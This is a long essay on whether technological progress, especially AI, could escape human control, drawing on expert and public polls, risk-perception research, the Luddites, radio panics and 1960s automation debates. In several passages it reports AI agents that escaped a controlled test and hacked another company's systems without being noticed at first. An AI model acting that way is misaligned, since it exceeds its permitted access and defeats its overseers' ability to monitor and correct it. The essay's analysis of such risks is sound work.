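# Whether technological progress could escape human control, and how that fear differs from fear of technology itself

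## What experts and the public say they fear

People who worry about where technology is going may fear that humans will lose control of it, that its owners or users will misuse it, or that it will change more than society can absorb. They may also fear the technology itself, even when it does what its makers intend. Few survey questions separate these four worries, so surveys rarely show how common each one is.

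### A forecast for 2020

In 2006 the Pew Internet & American Life Project (a US research group) and Elon University in North Carolina asked 742 engineers, officials, writers and other internet specialists to judge seven scenarios for 2020 (Anderson and Rainie, 2006, *The Future of the Internet II*). In one scenario, software agents and distributed control had pushed people out of some key activities, such as surveillance, security and tracking. Technology beyond human control was creating dangers and dependencies that nobody would notice until it was too late to undo them, and change kept accelerating along a "J-curve".

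Forty-two percent agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. These shares apply only to the 742 respondents. The researchers emailed experts they had selected, asked them to invite colleagues, and collected answers between 30 November 2005 and 4 April 2006. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived outside North America.

The scenario also combined several claims in one question. A respondent could expect automated surveillance and still doubt that it would be irreversible. According to Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006), the chapter on the written answers, many engineers and computer scientists who disagreed objected to the words "impossible to reverse", while many sociologists, government workers and policy makers thought parts of the scenario deserved serious discussion. Others treated speed and control separately. Rob Atkinson,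 who headed a technology policy institute, wanted the J-curve to be as steep as possible because automation would free people from drudgery.

Those who disagreed mostly argued that people control what they design. David Clark of MIT expected automated agents to be everywhere but thought society would keep its ability to regulate them. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, remarked that no computer could yet stop someone from pulling its plug. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research thought no technical change was irreversible so long as humans controlled the police and other armed power, though he allowed that the reversal might take the form of a social and economic collapse. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University said that machines had already taken over the work of telephone operators without creating dangerous dependence.

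On the other side, the common theme was complexity. The writer Howard Rheingold said that operators already could not always predict and control the power grid, which was why sections of it periodically failed. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union thought that people were installing networks faster than they were learning how failures spread through them. Elle Tracy, a consultant, blamed an industry that valued programming skill above testing. Henry Potts of University College London saw the problem already in finance, where traders' use of standard decision-making software had produced unplanned effects. None of these arguments depends on machines being hostile or even very intelligent.

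Some respondents feared the people controlling the machines more than the machines themselves. Anderson and Rainie report that some people who rejected the scenario worried that the leaders in charge of the technology would abuse their power. Amos Davidowitz of the Institute of World Affairs expected the main trouble to come from service providers and data-mining software with malignant intent. These are fears of misuse, which presuppose that somebody controls the technology.

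The scenario failed as a forecast for 2020. Automated monitoring had spread widely by then, but governments and companies still ran it and could change it or switch it off. The dissenters' conclusion has held up better than their reasons. Baker's plug helps only an operator who knows that there is something to unplug. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The programmer Seth Finkelstein had dismissed the scenario in 2006 as a bogeyman that is always about 20 years away, but by 2026 pollsters were asking the general public about it.

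### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports which of two threats concerned respondents more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12% offered no opinion. According to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain.

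Americans who put human misuse first in the poll's forced choice may also fear loss of control, because a forced choice shows only which fear ranks higher. In the same poll, 73% said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 52% put misuse first, at least a quarter of the sample must have both made that choice and been concerned about human survival.

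Polls that ask about each worry separately confirm that the two overlap rather than divide the public into two camps. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, the same order Quinnipiac found. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarizes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which respondents rated risks one at a time. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would be lost, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 33% that humans would go extinct.

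Psychologists have measured how closely the two worries go together, at least in their extreme form. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, gave 300 online participants ten conspiracy statements about AI. Five cast governments, corporations or other people as the plotters, and five cast AI itself. Participants who agreed with one set tended to agree with the other (r = .78), and a factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying attitudes that explain a set of answers, found only one. The one-attitude model fitted well on only two of three statistical criteria, and conspiracy beliefs are not ordinary worries. But if ordinary worries are at all similar, a question that makes people pick one asks them to separate worries that most of them do not separate.

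Quinnipiac's question also left out one kind of lost control, the possibility that nobody can steer the pace and direction of AI development as a whole. Both of its options concern harm from particular systems.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The summer's incidents and the industry's own calls for a slowdown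 had made news by then, but the unease about pace predated them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, with slightly different answer options.

"Too fast" can mean too fast to control or too fast to adjust to, and people interviewed by the Associated Press viewed the pace of AI differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and added that AI would evolve and he could do nothing to control it. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, also thought that such a technology, once rolling, "progresses fast on its own", but the speed did not really bother her.

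Most of these numbers suggest that people do not fear technology itself. When Quinnipiac offered four statements about what US AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad one, The Straits Times reports. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In the October ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally. People who feared technology itself would not be expected to answer this way. Respondents seem to object to how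 companies are developing AI, and how quickly.

This interpretation should not be pushed too far, for two reasons. First, some answers do look like aversion. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. More of them expected it to make life better for the average person than worse (45.4% to 34.9%), even though 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Second, people may oppose stopping AI for reasons other than liking it. Most of CBS's respondents thought that the US needed to develop AI to stay competitive, and needed to do so faster than China. Someone who dislikes AI but believes that a rival will build it anyway will also answer "slow down" rather than "stop". That answer reflects a belief about who controls the course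 of technology more than an attitude to machines.

Support for stopping AI development also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organization that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of US adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety, about twice Quinnipiac's 30%. Its respondents could support both a pause and slow, heavily regulated development, and nearly three-quarters supported the second, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one statement. A large group would probably accept a pause but prefer something milder.

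People can believe AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without ranking it among their main concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while six percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

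The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* gives the standard account of why some hazards alarm people more than others. In the studies behind it, people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new each one was, how well science understood it and how far people could control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so two dimensions captured most of the differences. Slovic called the first one dread. It combines a perceived lack of control with the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. He called the second "unknown risk". Hazards rate high on it when they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted it strictly regulated, and this link was stronger than the one between unknown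 risk and the desire for regulation.

Two of the four worries about technology fit this scheme fairly well. Fear of losing control belongs with dread. Worry about how far a technology will reach and how society will adjust belongs with unfamiliarity, and should fade as people gain experience. The other two, misuse and aversion to the technology itself, have no dimension of their own. A rating of "uncontrollable" also leaves unclear who lacks control. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may call it uncontrollable because she cannot control it, although its operators can.

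In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) describe AI as a typical example of a risk that is very new and seems hard to control, which would place it high on both dimensions. They sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks, and put 29.1% in a group they call "Extreme Alarm". The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it also considered speeding, impaired driving and other dangers on local roads. Part of what pollsters record as fear of AI is therefore a general readiness to see danger.

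Questionnaires that measure several fears in the same person give a better test of whether the fears are distinct. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave one of these, the AI Anxiety Scale, to 324 twins from Beijing aged 25 to 35. Its 21 statements fall into four groups: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, humanlike machines, and losing control. A typical statement about losing control reads "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may lead to robot autonomy." Participants were most anxious about losing control, averaging 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by jobs (4.80), humanlike machines (3.71) and learning (3.08).

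The same people filled in a second questionnaire, on attitudes to robots. One part covers personal unease, with statements such as "Robots scare me", and another covers worries about effects on society, such as people becoming lazier. Fear of losing control correlated with personal unease at r = .03 and with the worries about society at r = .04. (When the researchers repeatedly drew one twin from each pair, to account for twins being alike, the figures were −.01 and .14.) Fear of losing control was also unrelated to whether a person would feel relaxed with a robot at home. In this sample, being frightened of robots predicted almost nothing about whether a person feared losing control of AI.

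That is the clearest evidence here that fear of losing control differs from fear of technology itself. But it comes from one fairly small and young group, and the two questionnaires cover slightly different subjects, AI in one and robots in the other, which would weaken any correlation. The control statements also cover malfunction and misuse as well as autonomy, so they measure more than their label suggests.

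Results from a different scale fit Slovic's scheme less neatly. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, studied 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants rated their fear of four things, including robots that decide and act on their own. Those who found uncertainty hard to bear were more afraid. Feeling in charge of one's own life had no direct relation to the fear, although the questions measuring that feeling were few and not very reliable. So fear of autonomous machines, which should belong to the dread dimension, went together with discomfort about the unknown. Control and unfamiliarity are separate ideas, but a machine that acts for itself is hard to control partly because it is hard to predict, and people may well react to both at once.

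### The people behind the machines

The control part of the AI Anxiety Scale is officially called "sociotechnical blindness". The term comes from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's 2017 paper *AI Anxiety*, where it describes a mistake rather than a fear. They argued that people who talk about AI getting out of control consider only the program and overlook the people who fund it, design it, connect it to other systems and decide where to use it. They also argued that people hear a program called "autonomous" and imagine that it has interests and a will, as a person does, and that people picture technology as developing by itself when every stage depends on human decisions. Johnson and Verdicchio still thought there were good reasons to be anxious about AI, because of what people and institutions were doing with it.

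Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, had made much the same point in the 2006 survey. In an answer that Pew Research Center printed, she wrote that humans always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who says the computer won't allow something, when people decided to program it that way and to limit what the agent could override. Quinnipiac's 52% can be read as the public's version of this argument.

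People are behind every machine, but they can be involved at every step without having control, which means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Rheingold's grid had owners, engineers and operators, and sections of it still failed in ways that none of them wanted. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems had designers and a test team. Identifying these people settles who is responsible, but not whether they could have foreseen the outcome or stopped it in time. The same is true of technological progress as a whole. Each company may decide freely, and their combined decisions may still produce a pace that none of them would have chosen.

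Johnson and Verdicchio answer that people chose to run systems they could not oversee, and can choose otherwise. This is sound advice about where to look for remedies, but whether it is enough depends on how quickly the systems improve and whether those in charge get a second chance after a failure.

Experts now disagree about these same questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had human coders check a sample. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and much less over values or present facts. Podcast guests, like Pew's 742 respondents, are not a random sample, but the pattern is clear in individual cases. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy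 both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new danger, as they have before. Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, which is close to what the engineers of 2006 were disputing when they objected to "impossible to reverse".

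## Machine-breaking and the radio panic: fears of technologies that stayed under control

LeCun expects people to cope with AI because they have coped with earlier dangers. Others argue more sweepingly that people have always feared new technology and always been wrong, so they must also be wrong to fear losing control of AI. Two standard examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, and the alarm over children and radio in the 1930s and 1940s. In both cases the machines did what their owners intended, and people objected to the results.

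### Which frames the Luddites broke

The first Luddites made their living with machines. They were framework knitters in and around Nottinghamshire who knitted stockings on frames, hand-operated machines that the trade had used for two centuries. Most rented their frames and took in work from hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade. They owed the rent every week whether or not they produced anything, as the historian Adrian Randall recounts in *Engines of Mischief* (2006).

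By 1811 hosiers were cutting piece rates, and outsiders had bought frames to rent out, which drew more workers into the trade. Some hosiers had begun to make stockings on wide frames. Knitters made each stocking in one piece on a standard frame, but on a wide frame someone with little training could knit a flat sheet of fabric to be cut into stockings and sewn up at the back. The knitters called these "cut-ups" a fraud on the buyer that would ruin the trade, though they had never objected when the same wide frames made pantaloons.

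Their first protest did no lasting damage. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled frames that made cut-ups by removing the jack-wires. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold broke at least 50 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended the old prices for stockings made in one piece, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. In the autumn, trade worsened, cut-ups spread and the breaking resumed. At Bulwell in November, attackers forced their way into a hosier's house after the defenders had shot one of them dead. They smashed the furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

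Later the knitters also broke standard frames whose owners paid reduced rates, and some operated by women. *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, gives the text of a declaration issued on 1 January 1812 in the name of the movement's imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. In it, the knitters said they would destroy frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, and any frame whose owner did not pay the worker in coin. The same frame could therefore become a target if its owner changed what the worker was paid. The knitters claimed a legal right to destroy these frames under a charter of Charles II.

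Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He argued that it was an ordinary way for workers without strike funds to put pressure on employers. Knitters were scattered across many villages, so their strikes were hard to organize and easy to break, but no strikebreaker could work a smashed frame. Workers in other disputes burned hayricks or cut up finished cloth for the same purpose. When workers did attack new machines, they were often selective. Lancashire crowds in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

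Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire best. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, wanted to get rid of the shearing frame altogether because it would end their trade. Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire felt the same about steam-powered looms. Even so, when croppers came to James Brook's workshop near Huddersfield, they smashed the one shearing frame he had bought, which he had already taken apart, and left his other shears undamaged. Randall also doubts that the old kind of bargaining still worked by 1812, since it needed employers and magistrates who would respond, and hardly any in the north did.

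All these workers knew who directed the machines, and they wanted a say in it. The knitters broke machines, but they also turned to Parliament, collecting more than 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected it in July 1812. Parliament could have restricted cut-ups or set conditions for their manufacture but chose not to, so people other than the knitters controlled the course of this technology.

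Randall describes small cloth-finishing employers who reluctantly bought shearing frames because large mills were undercutting them, and Hobsbawm thought most capitalists adopted new machines mainly to avoid bankruptcy. These employers controlled their machines but had little choice about owning them. This was the closest the Luddite years came to a loss of control over technological progress, but only the small employers lost control, since Parliament could have eased the pressure on them.

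### The state's answer, and whether the workers were right

Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony when UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812, made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame, or to enter a building by force to do so. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. The frame-breakers who came to trial in Nottinghamshire that month had acted before the new law, so the court tried them under the old one. Parliament repealed the Act in December 1813, after a debate on a replacement that would punish the offence with transportation for life, as Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill* records.

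The government also sent soldiers. Hobsbawm puts the force at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and Randall cites an estimate of 35,000 that includes local militia. In April 1812 troops helped William Cartwright defend his mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire against a night attack, and two Luddites died of their wounds. Later that month attackers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

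*Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813* covers the trials of 64 men before a special court. Three were hanged for Horsfall's murder and 14 more were hanged on 16 January, according to Executed Today's *1813*. The judge's speech, in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013), shows that nine of the 14 had robbed houses and five had attacked Cartwright's mill. None of them was hanged under the Frame Breaking Act, which covered only knitting and lace. The judge told them that they had acted on a "strange delusion" that machinery in the woollen trade harmed the workers it displaced. Scattered machine-breaking continued until 1816, when farm workers in East Anglia also destroyed threshing machines.

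Several groups of workers were right to fear that machines threatened their trades. By 1826, Griffin writes, power looms were displacing handloom weavers who were already short of work, and crowds in Lancashire broke about 1,000 looms in three days. By then, the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia had lost almost all its work to Yorkshire firms that used more machinery. Hobsbawm points out that the economist David Ricardo thought workers had good reason to oppose new machines.

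Riots against the first spinning jennies in the late 1760s, however, soon died down because the growing cotton industry employed the people the jennies had displaced. The radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites in 1816 that employers would spend the wages they saved on other labour, although by 1831 he had turned against threshing machines. War, blockade and bad harvests also hurt textile workers in these years, so it is hard to say how much of their distress came from machines. Cobbett's 1816 argument may well hold for a whole economy over several decades, but that was little help to a cropper of forty whose skill had lost its value.

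### Radio and the cycle of alarm

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, which Orben (2020) summarizes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. Preston concluded that more than half of the children were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of these stories were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. But this comparison cannot show whether the stories made children nervous or nervous children sought out the stories. Illness might also have kept some children at home, where they could listen to the radio more.

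Americans owned about 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, thought radio worse than any earlier medium because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Her complaint was about lost control, but only over what children heard at home. Broadcasters still decided what to transmit, the government licensed them, and listeners could turn their sets off.

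Orben, a psychologist, uses the radio scare to introduce a cycle that she also finds in the alarms over comic books, television, video games and social media. It begins when people assume that a new technology changes all its users in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. She cites a 1998 study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology was an autonomous force that nobody could stop. People connect the technology with a problem that already worries them, such as youth crime, and worry mainly about children and other people with little power.

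Politicians then take up the issue, because defending children wins them attention with little risk, and they pass the question to scientists. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and Senator Estes Kefauver became well known for investigating them. Restrictions followed, but adolescent aggression remained as much of a problem as before.

The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the last medium to the new one. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. It takes years of work before they ask which children it might harm, and through which content and uses. By then a newer technology has usually arrived, public attention and research money move to it, and other researchers start again with the first question.

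On this account, most panics end because people find something else to worry about. The alarm about television continued even after early studies found that it did not make children more aggressive. Parents stopped worrying about radio though no one had settled whether Preston was right. The fading of a fear is therefore weak evidence that it was false.

### The argument from past false alarms

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro argue that fear of a technology rises while few people know it, peaks, and declines as the public discovers its benefits. Newspapers once blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay. Grady and Castro thought generative AI was in the rising phase when they wrote, so they advised policymakers to put off any rules aimed at it. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James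 Lewis, a technology specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, including the Luddites' fear for their jobs.

The strongest version is an argument from base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Harmless technologies alarm people almost as reliably as dangerous ones do, so alarm is weak evidence that a new technology is dangerous. Suppose that one technology in 20 is as dangerous as people fear, and that people are alarmed by all of the dangerous ones and nine in ten of the others. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds of danger, 1 to 19, by the ratio of those two rates, 1/0.9. Learning that people are alarmed then raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 5.5%.

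This argument is a sound warning against treating fear as evidence. Polls from 2026 show that most Americans worry about AI, but their worry is very little evidence that AI is dangerous. The argument does not apply to other kinds of evidence, such as test results or a detailed account of how a failure would happen. And a 5% chance of harm is not reassuring if the harm would be permanent.

The starting figure of one in 20 is invented, and the historical record doesn't provide a good replacement, because many of the alarms on the usual lists were not simply false. The Luddites were wrong only if they claimed that machines would reduce employment in general, but they were mostly talking about their own trades. Lewis's list includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Covid-19 followed almost at once and, by Lewis's own figure, killed 7 million people.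 Grady and Castro mock the composer John Philip Sousa for his 1906 attack on recorded music, but concede that he had a legitimate complaint about companies copying composers' work.

Some alarms also changed the outcome. After farm workers destroyed threshing machines across southern England in 1830, Hobsbawm notes, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Programmers spent years before 2000 correcting software that stored only two digits of the year, and many people then took the quiet New Year as proof that the warnings had been silly. The lists also leave out warnings that were correct, such as the early ones about asbestos, because nobody remembers those as panics. Lewis himself makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a real threat to human existence.

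A more basic problem is that most of these cases were disputes about the effects of things that stayed under human control, such as novels, jazz, radio and stocking frames. Being wrong about jazz and teeth is almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of a technology. The closer precedents are fears that something would spread or grow irreversibly, including a few physical and biological ones that scientists investigated, and forecasts such as Pew's 2006 scenario.

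There are few past alarms of that kind, and a short record supports only a weak conclusion. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, puts the chance that the next alarm is true at (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of the last n were true. That gives about 3% after thirty false alarms in a row and 20% after only three. The second figure is higher because there are fewer cases to learn from, not because there is more evidence of danger. The record is even less useful for human extinction, since nobody would be left to count an alarm that had come true.

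Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that anyone can dismiss a record of mistaken fears by narrowing the comparison until no cases remain, and that people in the middle of a panic usually believe their case is the exception. Gruenberg said radio was an exception because parents could not keep it out. The policymakers who called technology unstoppable in 1998 were also making a claim about control. So people have felt a loss of control before, and they generally adjusted in ways they had not foreseen. American musicians feared that records would put them out of work, and in 1942 their union banned its members from recording. The dispute ended with royalties for the musicians. Anyone who says AI is different should therefore explain, with evidence, why the usual adjustments would fail this time.

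That is a fair demand, and only evidence about AI can meet it. Critics of the stocking frame and the radio could not have met it, because neither machine ever acted outside human control. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in 2026 did something their developers had not intended and did not notice at first. That incident is relevant evidence, though it does not show that people could lose control for good.

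Grady and Castro's forecast has done poorly so far. They expected fear to subside as people grew familiar with generative AI, but by March 2026 Americans were using AI more and had a lower opinion of it. This does not refute them, because their cycle has no timetable, and by their account the panic over books lasted for most of the nineteenth century. But the lack of a timetable also means that a government cannot use the cycle to judge when it has waited too long.

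Orben accepts much the same history but recommends nearly the opposite. She thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a technology that really is harmful. She also draws on David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's harms are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore favours early, provisional rules that policymakers can correct as researchers evaluate them, whereas Grady and Castro would wait for the fear to pass. Waiting is reasonable if people can still change course afterwards, which depends on the technology and how much they have built around it by then.

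## Automation since the 1960s: when adjusting to a technology becomes losing control of it

In March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson against waiting to see how automation turned out. Official unemployment had been at least 5.5% since 1960, and computers were starting to run assembly lines and do secretarial work. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. Unlike the Luddites, the group that wrote to Johnson wanted more machines, but it feared that American institutions would not adjust to them in time.

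### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and the Detroit car worker James Boggs. Its memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", which meant joining computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum concerned cybernation.

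The committee argued that Americans got their share of what the economy produced by holding a job, but that cybernated machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. Workers who lost their jobs would buy less, so other workers would lose theirs too, and poverty would persist while factories that could have supplied everyone stood idle. As evidence, the committee cited output per hour of work, which had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, and unemployment of about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers. It put the true number of people without work at over 8 million, twice the official count, because the statistics left out people who had given up looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

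The committee's main proposal was to give every family a legal right to an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, it wanted public works, cheap housing and 100,000 additional teachers a year. It opposed slowing technology down to give industry time to adapt, but suggested that the government use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation to reduce hardship.

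The committee worried that nobody had tried to bring cybernation under public control or adjust to it, but it was confident that planners answerable to elected bodies could take charge once they tried. Some of the memorandum still reads like a warning that people were losing control of technology. For example, the committee wrote that Americans were being swept along by the three revolutions "while assuming they have them under control".

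### What the national commission found

The White House replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Congress agreed in August 1964, and the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

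The commission first asked whether technological progress had sped up. It had no direct measure, so it used output per hour of work in the private economy, which also reflects education and investment. Output per hour had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. At 2%, it doubles in about 35 years, and at 3.2% in about 22. Much of the acceleration came from farming, and in the rest of the private economy the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%.

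New inventions were also reaching the market sooner. The commission ordered a study of 20 major innovations, in which the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after 1945. That was still a long time, and the commission concluded that most of the discoveries that would matter economically by 1976 were already visible. It found that the pace had increased without a sharp break, and it expected no such break in the next decade.

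On unemployment it relied on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more, the economy needs fewer workers for the same output. A growing labour force adds people who need jobs, while shorter hours spread the work among more people. Unemployment therefore falls only when

growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − rate at which hours fall.

The commission expected that in the following years output per hour across the economy, including government, would grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while average hours would fall by 0.3% to 0.4%. Output would then have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment had risen. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell. The unemployment rate was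 5.1% when Congress created the commission and 4.0% when the commission finished its work. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, gives 3.8% for the month the commission's report was published.

Unemployment fell most among workers with the least schooling. In 1965 the rate for those with eight years of school or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely changed. If machines had made poorly educated workers unemployable, a tax cut would not have brought so many of them back to work. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the workers they find most attractive and go further back only when they need more people. Workers with little education and those who face discrimination are at the back, so they are hired only when total demand is high enough.

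The commission took the job losses seriously. Farm employment had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many who left, especially Black families from the rural South, found only poverty in the cities. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. The commission therefore recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people no one else would hire, which was surprisingly close to what the committee had asked for. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, and several of them also wanted national economic planning.

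The fall in unemployment was an imperfect test of who was right, because spending on the Vietnam War was rising by the time the commission reported, and the 1964 committee had argued that military spending was hiding the damage done by automation. But jobs did not disappear in the following decade. About 86 million Americans were in work in 1975, in the middle of a severe recession, compared with the commission's forecast of 88.7 million at very low unemployment. The committee was wrong at least about the timing. The commission considered only the next ten years, so it did not answer what would happen if machines could one day do nearly all work.

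Within those ten years, the government had what it needed to control unemployment. It wanted a lower rate, it could measure the rate every month, and when it cut taxes the rate came down. The commission blamed the earlier high rates on "passive public policy", which implies that the government had control but did not use it.

### Late adjustment and the pace of law

The sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of trouble "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He meant the delay between a change in technology and the changes in laws, customs and institutions that it calls for. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states did not require employers to compensate them until after 1910. For decades, injured workers had to sue under rules suited to small workshops. Ogburn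 was describing a delay, not a permanent condition, and the compensation laws did eventually come.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains how waiting can make a technology harder to control. Nobody can foresee a technology's social effects while it is young and easy to change, and once it is established, it is hard to change, which is the point Orben took from him. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Farm machinery fits this pattern. Few people in 1947 could have predicted how mechanical cotton pickers would affect northern cities, and by 1964 the farm jobs were gone.

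Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and avoiding heavy commitments to those that are not, rather than concluding that control was impossible. Others go further and want regulators to step in before a technology spreads. The Technology Liberation Front post objects that people who call for early control seldom explain what the rules should be, and predicts that society will muddle through as it has before. Muddling through works when mistakes can be reversed, but Collingridge doubted that they could be.

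Lawyers call their version of this worry the pacing problem. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes described it as a law of modern life that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change in small steps. Downes was fairly cheerful about the gap because he thought it left innovators free.

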